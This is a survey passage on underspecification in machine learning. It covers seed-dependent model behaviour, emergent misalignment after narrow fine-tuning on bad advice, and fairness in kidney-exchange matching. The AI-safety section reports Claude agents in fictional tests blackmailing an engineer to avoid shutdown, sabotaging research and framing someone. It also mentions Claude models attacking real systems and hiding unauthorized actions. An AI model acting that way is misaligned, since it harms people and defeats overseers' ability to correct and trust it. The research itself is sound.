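D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a simplified network that fits its data with the minimum-norm solution, which gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero. Two such networks with different random components have the same error on ordinary inputs. But a small shift in the inputs can roughly triple either network's error while hardly affecting the other's.

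The medical results are more mixed. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease differed only in the random starting weights for fine-tuning. Their accuracy varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from training than on the ordinary test. Only 287 images came from the new camera type, against 3,712 in the ordinary test, but the difference remained after the researchers allowed for the smaller sample (p = 0.007). The researchers also compared two of the copies in detail and found that their risk estimates were about equally reliable for each familiar camera type but differed markedly in reliability for the new one.

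The evidence was weaker for ten copies of a skin-condition classifier. Accuracy within some skin types varied more than overall accuracy, but sampling noise could easily explain the variation for three of the four types tested. The p-value for the fourth was 0.03. If the four tests were independent, chance would produce at least one value that low about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

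D'Amour and colleagues tested how genetic risk scores are affected by a choice that researchers make by convention. These scores add up the effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, in this case pressure inside the eye. People often inherit neighbouring variants together, so researchers group them and keep one from each group. The team built 1,000 scores by varying which ones they kept. The scores did about equally well on British participants in a large health database, but their performance varied far more on participants from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between a score's performance in the two populations was only 0.135. A popular program's standard choices did slightly better than random ones for the British participants and no better for the others.

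For language, D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, from scratch with five random seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times. The resulting 100 models identified whom a pronoun refers to with 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy. The stress test used sentences whose wording settles the answer, without any need to assume that a nurse is a woman or a mechanic a man. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 among different types of model, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type.

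On a second task, rating how similar two sentences are, this correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. On both tasks, it was largely unrelated to the models' accuracy. The pronoun models also tended to cluster by pretraining run, so some of the difference between them probably arose before fine-tuning.

### Choosing a model by what it should do

If many models are equally accurate, whoever specifies the objective can add a requirement and keep only the models that meet it. D'Amour and colleagues argue that the added requirement should not reduce accuracy on the ordinary test when underspecification is the main problem. Their evidence includes a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. Fifteen copies of the model scored similarly on the ordinary test but relied to different degrees on the time of day and on which blood tests doctors had ordered. Both can reflect a patient's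 health, but also a hospital's routines, which may differ at another hospital. In a preliminary experiment, a version without access to the time of day scored just as well on the ordinary test.

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, tested the idea more fully on records of 85,432 US prostate-cancer patients, using models that predict whether a patient will be alive ten years after treatment. An ordinary model sometimes predicted higher survival for a worse cancer stage, which no clinician would expect among otherwise similar patients. The researchers surveyed five clinicians and identified nine features, including age and tumour stage, for which a higher value should never increase predicted survival. They then trained models constrained to follow these rules.

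With about 68,000 training patients, the constrained and unconstrained models both had an AUC of 0.77. Given one patient who survived and one who died, either model would rank them correctly about 77% of the time. But only the unconstrained model predicted better survival for more advanced cancer. In a separate comparison, Vallon and colleagues trained both kinds of model on 100 to 8,000 patients, with 300 random samples at each size. The constraints improved accuracy with 100 or 200 patients and made no clear difference beyond that. The gap between the two models' predictions shrank as the training set grew, but levelled off above zero.

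The model was equally accurate with the clinicians' rules, but this doesn't show that the rules were correct. Constraints that contradicted the clinicians' expectations did reduce accuracy, which is some evidence that they were. The rules also cover only nine of the 23 features and don't fully determine the rest of the model.

Vallon and colleagues also asked whether clinicians could choose the better model by looking at individual predictions. Six clinicians each reviewed 36 patients, comparing two charts per patient that showed which features had most influenced each model. The more the models' explanations differed for a patient, the more likely the clinician was to prefer the constrained model (p = 0.031). The evidence is modest because only one clinician judged each patient and the models had learned from just 400 patients. But it suggests that people specifying an objective may sometimes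 recognize the model they want even if they did not write down the rule in advance.

Choosing among models requires seeing the alternatives, and retraining with new seeds may produce only a few kinds. Teney and colleagues instead train several models together and penalize any two that respond to the same changes in an input. A second penalty discourages the models from using changes that don't occur in natural images, since otherwise they could differ in ways that never matter. In one example, three models agreed on whether a man in a photograph was wearing glasses but relied on different parts of the image.

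Someone still has to choose among these models, using an expert's knowledge or test data from new conditions. Teney and colleagues describe an "underspecification gap" between the information in a dataset and the information needed for the desired behaviour, and argue that scaling up the data and the network alone won't close it.

Another approach is to average the models instead of choosing one. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the starting weights. The networks were about equally accurate but often gave inconsistent explanations for the same prediction, and averaging several of them made the explanations more consistent. D'Amour and colleagues are more cautious about averaging, because it mixes models that work well in new conditions with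 models that don't. If most of the networks rely on the wrong cue, their average will probably rely on it too.

### Language models and the effect of scale

Later studies found similar variation in reward models, which score a language model's answers according to human preferences, and in agents that learn by trial and error. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models and found that they were similarly accurate on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data, especially when they came from different pretraining runs. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that agents that do equally well in training can pursue different goals in a new setting, depending on the seed.

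Repeating the pretraining of a language model is expensive, so the most thorough studies use small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was stable, apart from two runs in which the training loss had suddenly jumped. Agreement between runs on individual answers was moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Measured gender bias also varied a lot between runs, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this reflects small and unreliable tests more than real differences. The same doubt may apply to some earlier findings on BERT.

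*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) uses some of the same runs to measure how much the models' next-word probabilities differed during training. The copies became more alike while they learned how common each word is, diverged sharply as they began to use context, and then slowly converged again. Copies of the larger models converged faster in this last phase, and copies of the smallest never really did. For rare words, the copies' predictions differed more at the end of training than at the start, although they had improved throughout.

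This suggests that scale helps, as do results from image models. Pairs of ResNet-50 models disagreed on 16% of ordinary images and 51% of ObjectNet images, while pairs of the larger BiT models disagreed on 6% and 25%. Some of this reduction follows from higher accuracy alone, since two models that are each right 99% of the time can disagree on at most 2% of inputs. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* cites a rule of thumb that independently trained models disagree about as often as each is wrong. However, the BiT models were not independent, because they all started from the same pretrained network. Their accuracy also varied more than that of the ResNet-50 models on images with altered contrast.

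Larger networks may also have more solutions available, but *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that a larger set of equally good models did not necessarily bring more disagreement about predictions or about which features mattered.

*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of 1.3-billion-parameter models on many benchmarks still varied widely across eight seeds, even when the training data came in the same order and only the starting weights changed. The models' skill at predicting text, the measure closest to the training objective, was relatively stable.

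For larger models, most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used three random seeds to fine-tune three copies of a model with about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. Two copies scored 76.2 and 76.4 on the test but failed to put the answer in the requested format 10% and 3% of the time, respectively. The third scored 68.7, which shows that training can be unstable but isn't a case of underspecification, because its score was not tied with the others. All three copies reasoned in Greek, so some behavior did not vary with the seed.

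In some cases, the seed changed the size of an effect more than its direction. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) found that training a model to answer in a certain style increased stereotyped answers by 0.57 to 1.24 percentage points across three seeds, although only the largest increase was clearly more than noise. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that fine-tuning always made models more harmful, but one small model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned models of up to 671 billion parameters with two seeds each, and for three models a side effect was statistically significant with only one seed.

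Scale has therefore reduced disagreement on ordinary inputs, but seeds still affect behaviour in some of the largest models tested. How much they matter at that size is hard to say, partly because the largest set of repeated pretraining runs that van der Wal and colleagues list, ten models with 7 billion parameters each, has not been released by its creators. Fine-tuning studies probably understate the variation, because all their copies start from a single pretraining run. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that, in models of up to 1 billion parameters, the pretraining run affects which harmful requests get past a model's refusals more than the pretraining data does.

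## Why training on narrow bad advice produces a broadly misaligned model

D'Amour and colleagues warned that retrained copies of a model can agree even when their training data leave a choice open. This seems to happen with language models fine-tuned on harmful advice. At least two very different models fit such data, and training usually produces the more dangerous one.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained language models on code with security holes. The models then sometimes responded to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored" with harmful answers that their developers had tried to prevent (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*). Researchers call this spread from a narrow task to general behaviour "emergent misalignment".

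The misaligned answers of models trained on insecure code were often incoherent, so later researchers wrote datasets of bad advice in ordinary prose, on subjects such as medicine and finance. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that their datasets produce more consistent and coherent misalignment than earlier ones. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues found in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* that training a model to stop refusing requests in a narrow area such as cybersecurity can also cause broad misalignment.

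Suppose the fine-tuning data consist entirely of medical questions with bad answers. A model could learn the rule "answer medical questions badly" or the rule "answer questions badly". Both rules produce the same output for every training example and differ only on non-medical questions, such as whether to guarantee a friend's loan. Most people would probably expect the model to learn the first rule. Soligo and colleagues report that experts in a pre-registered survey, one whose plan researchers file before collecting answers, failed to predict that such narrow training would have a broad effect.

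### Forcing a model to stay narrow

The simplest explanation would be that the model cannot learn the narrow rule. Soligo and colleagues ruled this out by training a model that did learn it. They added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other subjects:

total loss = loss on the bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence on other subjects

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and is zero if they are identical. If the original model gives a sound answer with probability 0.99 and a harmful one with probability 0.01, and fine-tuning changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.6) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.4), or about 0.46. λ sets the weight of the divergence relative to the loss on the medical data.

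With a large enough λ, the model gives bad medical advice but still answers other questions much as it did before. The same network can therefore represent the narrow solution.

Weaker measures are less reliable. Under a small penalty, a model can appear narrow while the general solution is only suppressed, and scaling up the weight change brings the broad misalignment back. Mixing good advice on other subjects into the training data also works poorly. With too little good advice, the model still becomes broadly misaligned, and with too much, it barely learns to give bad medical advice.

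The medical data don't show how the model should answer a question about loans. The penalty works by adding to the objective a requirement that the model answer such questions as it did before.

### Efficiency and stability

The researchers compared the efficiency of the two solutions, meaning the loss each reaches for a given size of weight change. They multiplied each finished weight change by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the bad medical advice each time. The general solution reaches a lower loss than the narrow one, and with a smaller change. Gradient descent tends to stop at solutions near its starting point, so a solution that requires a smaller change has an advantage.

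A solution is more stable if its loss rises less when its weight change is perturbed. The test replaces the weight change x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is random noise of the same length as x and at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the result has the same length as x, so only the direction changes. At ε = 0.3, about 95% of the original change remains. As ε grows, the loss rises faster for the narrow solution than for the general one.

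A second test of stability starts from the finished narrow model, removes the penalty and continues training on the bad medical advice alone. The model then becomes generally misaligned, so ordinary training would not stay at the narrow solution even if it started there.

The general solution's lower loss is the least convincing of these results on its own, because the narrow model was trained with an extra penalty, which normally worsens performance on the original task. But after the penalty is removed and the loss function is the same for both solutions, training still moves the model from the narrow solution to the general one.

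The two solutions are also not exactly tied. The general solution has a lower training loss, so the objective itself partly determines which one training finds. Someone who wanted a model that gives bad medical advice would see no benefit in the lower loss, because it measures how much probability the model gives to the exact words of each bad answer. A small improvement in that probability has no bearing on whether the model should also be malicious about loans.

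One hypothesis is that the general solution fits better because it avoids rare but confident mistakes. For each example, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the training answer, so one confident miss adds as much to the loss as many slightly uncertain successes. A narrow model has to decide whether each question is medical. Suppose it recognizes 95% of the training questions as medical and gives the bad answer a probability of 0.95 on those, but mistakes the other 5% for non-medical questions and gives the bad answer a probability of only 0.01. A general model doesn't need to decide, and gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9 every time.

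| Model | Recognized questions (95%) | Missed questions (5%) | Average probability | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.903 | 0.279 |
| General | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.105 |

The narrow model gives the bad answers a slightly higher probability on average, but its loss is more than two and a half times as high.

Critics of this idea reply that language models are very good at telling whether a question is medical, and that in doubtful cases the model could assume that it is, which would not lead it to praise dictators. Defenders answer that uncertainty alone is enough to weaken a narrow model's bad advice. A question about how much protein to eat might belong to medicine or to cooking, and a narrow model that is 95% sure it is medical has to temper its bad answer a little, whereas the general model doesn't. If they are right, a narrow model should be less confident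 in its bad advice the less medical a question looks, which researchers could check.

### What pretraining supplies

The hypothesis assumes that "answer badly" is a single thing a model can learn. If wrong vitamin doses, insecure code and admiration for tyrants had nothing in common inside the network, training on one would not affect the others. Soligo and colleagues found evidence for the assumption in models fine-tuned on different datasets, which arrive at the same linear representation of general misalignment. This representation is a direction in the network's internal activity that researchers can use to control the misaligned behaviour. They also found that this direction has more influence than the narrow one when the model processes the kind of text it saw in pretraining.

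A team at OpenAI (Wang and colleagues, 2025) had looked for the origin of such a direction with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many separate features. According to Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, the OpenAI team computed the features from the pretrained model, then checked which became more prominent after narrow fine-tuning. One was a feature for an "evil persona", which is strongly active in the misaligned models. If this feature already existed before the fine-tuning on bad advice, the fine-tuning only had to strengthen it.

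The likely reason is that some behaviours occur together in human writing. A character who deliberately gives patients harmful advice is usually a villain in other ways too, and few texts describe someone who gives harmful medical advice but honest, careful financial advice. A model that predicts text well will have learned this, so a general villain is a shorter description of the training data than a character who is harmful only when giving medical advice. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues caution that talk of personas may describe a correlation more than a mechanism. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, come closer to a mechanism. They compared each neuron in fine-tuned models, including some with emergent misalignment, with the same neuron before fine-tuning, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining.

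A less dramatic explanation is that fine-tuning partly overwrites a model's safety training, and older habits from pretraining return. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found some evidence for this by building two datasets from chemistry questions on Stack Exchange, one with the most upvoted answers and the other with the most downvoted. Both caused broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers caused more. Since even the upvoted answers had this effect, part of it apparently doesn't require bad advice. Many other bad-advice datasets were written by a language model that researchers had told to be subtly harmful. People wrote the Stack Exchange answers, so the experiment also addresses the concern that the broad effect comes from something peculiar to machine-written text.

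If forgetting fully explained the misalignment, the misaligned models should resemble the pretrained model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues compared harmlessness scores question by question and found only a weak resemblance. On 320 questions designed to test for harmful behaviour, the average correlation was 0.30, which corresponds to about 9% of the variation between questions. All seven fine-tuned models they tested on these questions also had scores that differed significantly from the pretrained model's.

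A model's internal activity while reading a question, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, was a better predictor of its harmlessness scores afterwards, accounting for between 20% and 50% of their variation. So which questions a model will go wrong on is partly determined before it sees any bad advice. The rest must depend partly on the fine-tuning data, because different narrow datasets produce different patterns of scores.

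### Twenty-nine learning schedules

A different way of training might lead to the narrow solution without a penalty. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports a test of part of this idea using 29 learning-rate schedules, which set how the learning rate changes during training. Some lowered it smoothly, some restarted it at intervals, and some cycled it up and down. A restart or a sudden rise can move the weights from one low-loss region to another.

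Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. They looked for pairs of runs in which the run that had learned the advice better, as measured by lower training loss, also behaved better in general. The largest gap of this kind was small, and it shrank as they asked the models more questions, roughly as expected if it came from sampling noise. None of the schedules produced a model that learned the task and stayed well behaved elsewhere.

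In most of the other experiments, misalignment also rose as training loss fell. So if one dataset seems to cause more misalignment than another, the model may simply have learned it more thoroughly.

Twenty-nine failed schedules are moderate evidence that the general solution is hard to avoid. The runs varied only the schedule, using one model and one subject, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues point out that they may all have ended in the same low-loss region or in different regions with the same fault. Changing the optimizer, which altered the learned function in the stock forecasts, might have a larger effect.

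### How broad and how lasting

Some readers have objected that the misalignment is neither broad nor emergent. Soligo replied to one of them that the disagreement is mostly about definitions. Soligo and colleagues use "domain" to mean a category of subject matter, so they count it as generalization when a model trained on incorrect vitamin recommendations gives harmful answers to open questions unrelated to medicine. Someone who regards "harmful answers" as a single domain would say that the model has not generalized beyond it.

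The definition of emergent misalignment affects how much of it is measured. In the usual test, a second language model reads the answers and scores how aligned they are. The forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* argues for excluding some kinds of answer from the count, according to how far they generalize from the training data. For example, a model trained on insecure code might reply to "I am bored" with code, which is a failure but hardly malicious. Stricter counting would make the measured effect smaller but might not eliminate it.

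*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the broader misalignment caused by narrow fine-tuning, but questioned how robust the effect is. At first, a few well-behaved examples seemed to cure the models almost immediately, but this was largely due to response length. When the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning the same, the cure no longer held, and the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The paper also found only limited evidence for a stable internal signature of emergent misalignment.

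That last point conflicts with the shared direction that Soligo and colleagues found, and the disagreement is unresolved. Both groups agree that narrow training can produce broad misalignment. The result on length matters because a model can fit such data in many ways. People who read a set of good and bad answers will see a moral difference, but if the good answers also tend to be longer or shorter, a model can reduce its loss by learning the difference in length instead.

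### Which good training carries over

If a few thousand examples of bad advice can make a model bad in general, examples of good conduct might make one good in general. Anthropic tested this on its own models. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude models acting as agents had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research, or framed someone for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4.

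Training on about 10,000 examples in which the model faces a temptation much like the one in the test and doesn't give in reduced the rate of misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%. Training on new responses in which the model also discusses its values and explains why the misaligned action would be wrong reduced the rate to about 3%.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
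| None added | | 22% |
| Model resists a similar temptation | about 30 million | 15% |
| Model resists and explains its reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Model advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The dataset in the last row is the least like the test. In it, a user has the ethical problem and the model only gives advice, in an ordinary conversation without tools. It matched the largest dataset of temptations with one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did best overall on a separate automated audit of misaligned behaviour. This result depended heavily on the quality of the answers. The researchers had Claude revise each answer against its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When they skipped this step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%.

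The result in the second row is probably weak because the training examples were the model's own responses, with the bad ones filtered out. A model that already resists about four temptations in five will assign most of these examples a high probability, so they produce small gradients. A safety-trained model assigns harmful medical advice a very low probability, so each example changes the weights a lot. This may partly explain why the effects of bad examples seem to spread more easily than those of good ones.

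A model can also fit examples of resisting temptation either by learning to avoid blackmail in stories about being shut down or by learning why blackmail is wrong. Training on the test scenarios seems to favour the narrower lesson. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues regard this kind of training as risky because it improves the test score and so hides a remaining problem.

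The proposed explanation for the original failure is that safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat. When Claude acted as an agent in a dramatic scenario, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in such stories, and in science fiction they often behave badly. One piece of evidence is that the model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. Safety training had apparently attached good behaviour to the Claude character more than to the model as a whole.

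The researchers therefore tried to change those expectations by training models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably, none of them written to resemble the tests. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of unneeded tools to ordinary safety exercises also helped a little, presumably because "behave well only in plain chat" then fit the data less well.

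*Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) shows that this earlier material can change what a model learns from fine-tuning. Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models on documents discussing a written specification of the model's values, then gave them alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could learn different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents discussed. The fine-tuning examples were compatible with both sets of values, so the documents determined which set the model adopted.

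Removing unwanted examples is much less effective than supplying better ones. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits that a version of Google's Gemini picked up from fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in the fictional tests. They traced both largely to the teacher model, which had written the answers in the fine-tuning data. For some small sets of prompts, dropping the prompts did not remove the traits, but having a different teacher answer them did. Deleting an example doesn't specify what the model should do instead, so the old teacher's remaining answers may still teach it the same trait.

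Kutasov and colleagues say that they have no systematic evidence on how their methods work at larger scales, and that the methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. A later assessment from Anthropic is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues reported the best of many datasets they tried, while Lindsey described how such attempts usually turn out. Even Kutasov and colleagues' successful models gave different answers depending on whether someone asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think. Anthropic has used these techniques in every production model since Opus 4.5. By the end of 2026,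 Lindsey's team was helping to investigate why Claude models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions.

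## Which patients a kidney exchange matches when several plans are equally large

In the cases so far, the training data did not determine which solution to choose. A kidney exchange instead has a simple formula, which is to maximize the number of planned transplants. Often, many plans reach the same maximum but give kidneys to different patients.

### Swaps, cycles and chains

A healthy person can live with one kidney, so people with kidney failure sometimes have a relative or friend willing to donate one. But around 40% of living donors are medically incompatible with the patient they want to help, according to *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (Barkel, Colley and colleagues, 2025). A kidney exchange lets these incompatible pairs trade donors. In a two-way swap, each pair's donor gives a kidney to the other pair's patient. In a three-way cycle,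 the first donor gives to the second patient, the second donor to the third patient, and the third donor to the first.

Surgeons usually perform all the operations in a cycle at the same time, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. A three-way cycle therefore needs six simultaneous operations, and the whole cycle may fail if one patient falls ill or a late test finds an incompatibility. For these reasons, many programmes limit cycles to two or three pairs. A chain starts with an altruistic donor, who has no patient of their own. The patient who receives that kidney has a donor who gives to the next patient, and so on. Each patient receives a kidney before their donor gives one, so the operations don't have to be simultaneous, and chains can be longer than cycles.

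Doctors in South Korea carried out the first exchanges in 1991, and the Netherlands set up the first national programme in 2004. At regular intervals, a programme's software lists the possible transplants among everyone in the pool and selects a set of cycles and chains in which no one appears twice. If only two-way swaps are allowed, a fast method can find the largest set. With three-way cycles the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. Programmes usually write the problem as an integer program, in which each possible cycle or chain has a variable that is 1 if the plan includes it and 0 if not, and solve it with a general-purpose solver.

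### Three pairs and two transplants

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three patient-donor pairs. Pair 2 has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B. Pairs 1 and 3 each have a type B patient and a type A donor. Neither type can receive a kidney from the other, so pair 2 can swap with either pair 1 or pair 3, but pairs 1 and 3 can't swap with each other.

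Both plans give two transplants, and no plan gives three. Patient 2 receives a kidney either way. Details of the solver determine whether the other kidney goes to patient 1 or patient 3.

Such ties affect a large share of patients in bigger pools. Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues (2023), in *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences*, simulated pools of 10 to 70 pairs using US population characteristics, with cycles of up to three pairs. In pools of 70 pairs, an average of 29.5 patients, or about four in ten, appeared in some of the largest plans but not all, so the objective did not determine whether they received a kidney.

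### What a solver does when nobody tells it how to choose

Demeulemeester and colleagues use a small school-admissions problem to show that a solver can consistently favor one of several equally good solutions. A school has three places left and five applicants: a pair of twins who will only enroll together and three single students. The school can fill its places with the twins and any one of the single students, or with all three single students, so four solutions tie. Under their default settings, the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX always choose the three single students, whatever order the user enters the variables in, so the twins are never admitted even though nobody decided to exclude them.

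A lottery can give everyone the same chance. If the school admits the three single students 40% of the time and each of the other three combinations 20% of the time, every applicant has a 60% chance. Choosing each of the four combinations equally often would favour the twins, who appear in three of them. Another method puts the applicants in a random order, counting the twins as one entry. It goes through them in that order and rules out the combinations that leave each one out, unless that would rule out every combination still remaining.

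| Rule | Chance for the twins | Chance for each single student |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi or CPLEX, default settings | 0 | 1 |
| Even draw over the four solutions | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Random order of applicants | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Lottery that makes the lowest chance as high as possible | 3/5 | 3/5 |

As with the routes across town, a random draw has to be uniform over some chosen set. Here, giving every plan the same chance gives patients unequal chances of being matched, because some patients appear in more of the plans than others.

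### Twenty-five pools from a real exchange

Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026), in *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, measured how uneven patients' chances of being matched are. They object that current methods leave the choice of patients to "the whims of solvers". Their main test used 25 pools drawn from the historical records of a US exchange, the Alliance for Paired Kidney Donation. Each pool had 200 incompatible pairs and 10 altruistic donors. Plans had to match as many patients as possible, and could use cycles of up to three pairs and chains of any length.

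Chang and colleagues compared three procedures. The first ran the solver unmodified. Its answers varied somewhat from run to run, so they estimated each patient's chance of being matched by counting how often the patient appeared in the solver's plans over many runs. The second shuffled the order of the variables and constraints before each run. The third was a lottery over the largest plans, designed to make the lowest chance in the pool as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. Computing this lottery took about ten seconds per pool on a laptop.

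Pairs that the solver almost never matched had about a 1-in-5 chance under the lottery. Every plan in the lottery was as large as the solver's, so the lottery did not reduce the number of transplants, though it lowered the chances of patients whom the solver had favoured. Shuffling came close to the lottery, which moved only a further 2.7% of the total chance towards the patients least likely to receive a kidney. An even simpler version, which shuffles the pairs' labels before the program is written, worked almost as well.

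Demeulemeester and colleagues got much worse results from shuffling. In almost all of their 50 pools of 70 pairs, the patient with the lowest chance had less than 5% of the chance that the best lottery could guarantee. An even draw over the largest plans did as badly in 30 of the 50 pools. The random-order method always reached at least 40% of the best possible figure, in about the time it takes to find a single plan. (These figures are approximate, because the researchers stopped at 1,000 runs or plans per pool.)

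The teams disagree partly because they measured different things. Chang and colleagues compared chances across the whole pool, while Demeulemeester and colleagues looked at the worst-off patient among those who appear in some largest plan. Shuffling can help most of the neglected patients and still leave one with almost no chance. The second team's pools were also smaller and had no chains. Shuffling is probably a large improvement for very little work, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum chance.

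### Waiting times

A patient who isn't matched in one run may be matched in a later one, so Chang and colleagues also simulated 25 months of an exchange. Each month, one of the 25 pools arrived, matched pairs left, and unmatched pairs stayed. They repeated the simulation with the pools arriving in 30 different orders. The table gives waiting times for matched patients, in 30-day months.

| Procedure | Average, swaps only | 90th percentile, swaps only | Average, with three-way cycles | 90th percentile, with three-way cycles |
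|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 3.71 | 11.10 | 2.94 | 8.03 |
| Shuffled input | 3.53 | 10.43 | 2.80 | 7.45 |
| Lottery | 3.52 | 10.43 | 2.80 | 7.46 |

The median wait was one month in every case, and the number of patients matched hardly changed. With swaps only, the lottery shortened the average wait by about six days and the 90th percentile by about 20. Shuffling did equally well, partly because it gives unmatched pairs a new position among the new arrivals each month. Without shuffling or a lottery, a solver may leave the same pair unmatched month after month.

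These gains are modest, and the averages leave out most of the pairs in the simulation because they don't count those still waiting at the end. About 5,000 pairs arrived over the 25 months, and the exchange matched only about 1,240 of them with swaps alone and about 1,530 with three-way cycles.

### How many transplants fairness can cost

A lottery over the largest plans can't help a patient who appears in none of them. Suppose pairs 1 and 2 can swap, and pairs 2, 3 and 4 can form a three-way cycle. Pair 2 can take part in only one of these, so the largest plan is the cycle, and patient 1 never receives a kidney. To give patient 1 a chance, the exchange has to choose the swap some of the time, which means two transplants instead of three.

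How often it should choose the swap depends on the measure of fairness. Making the lowest patient's chance of a transplant as high as possible means choosing the swap half the time, for an average of 2.5 transplants. Another common measure is the product of all the patients' chances, which is largest when the swap is chosen one time in three, for an average of about 2.67.

Chang and colleagues prove that, with cycles of up to three pairs, any patient who belongs to some possible cycle can be in a plan that covers at most three fewer patients than the largest. In the worst case, the patient needs a three-way cycle with two other pairs, each of which is already in a different three-way cycle. Breaking those two cycles removes six patients from the plan, and the new cycle adds three. By the same argument, the loss is at most eight with cycles of up to four pairs. But in about half of the 25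 pools, plans with at most one patient fewer than the largest were enough to give everyone who belonged to a cycle some chance of a match.

An exchange that allowed only swaps would avoid this conflict, because every patient who can take part in a swap appears in some largest plan. The usual measures of fairness would then agree on a single lottery. But the exchange would lose far more transplants than it protected. Without chains, the largest plans in the 25 pools covered an average of 35 patients with swaps alone and 47 when three-way cycles were also allowed.

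So far, fairness has meant giving individual patients more equal chances. *Fairness-aware kidney exchange and kidney paired donation* (2025) distinguishes this from group fairness, which favours patients who are hard to match. Many of these patients are highly sensitized, meaning their immune systems would attack most donors' kidneys.

Favouring a group can mean losing more transplants. McElfresh and Dickerson (2017), in *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange*, show that in a standard theoretical model, giving priority to highly sensitized patients loses at most 2 transplants in 33. In their tests on 314 real pools from the US national programme, the loss could be much larger, especially if planned transplants often fell through, because reaching these patients tends to require longer cycles and chains. They propose a rule that drops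 the priority when it would lose too many transplants. In their tests the rule kept the loss below 20%, but when failures were common, it sometimes did nothing for the patients it was meant to help.

### Asking the public who should go first

A second objective can also break ties. Freedman and colleagues based theirs on moral judgements made by people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

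The researchers first asked 100 people to name four patient attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age was the most popular attribute to consider, with 80 mentions for and 10 against, although they had used age as an example in the question. Next came health habits that people are thought to control, such as drinking (53 for, 5 against), and other aspects of health (44 for, 9 against). Having dependents was a distant fourth (18 for, 5 against), so they kept only the first three.

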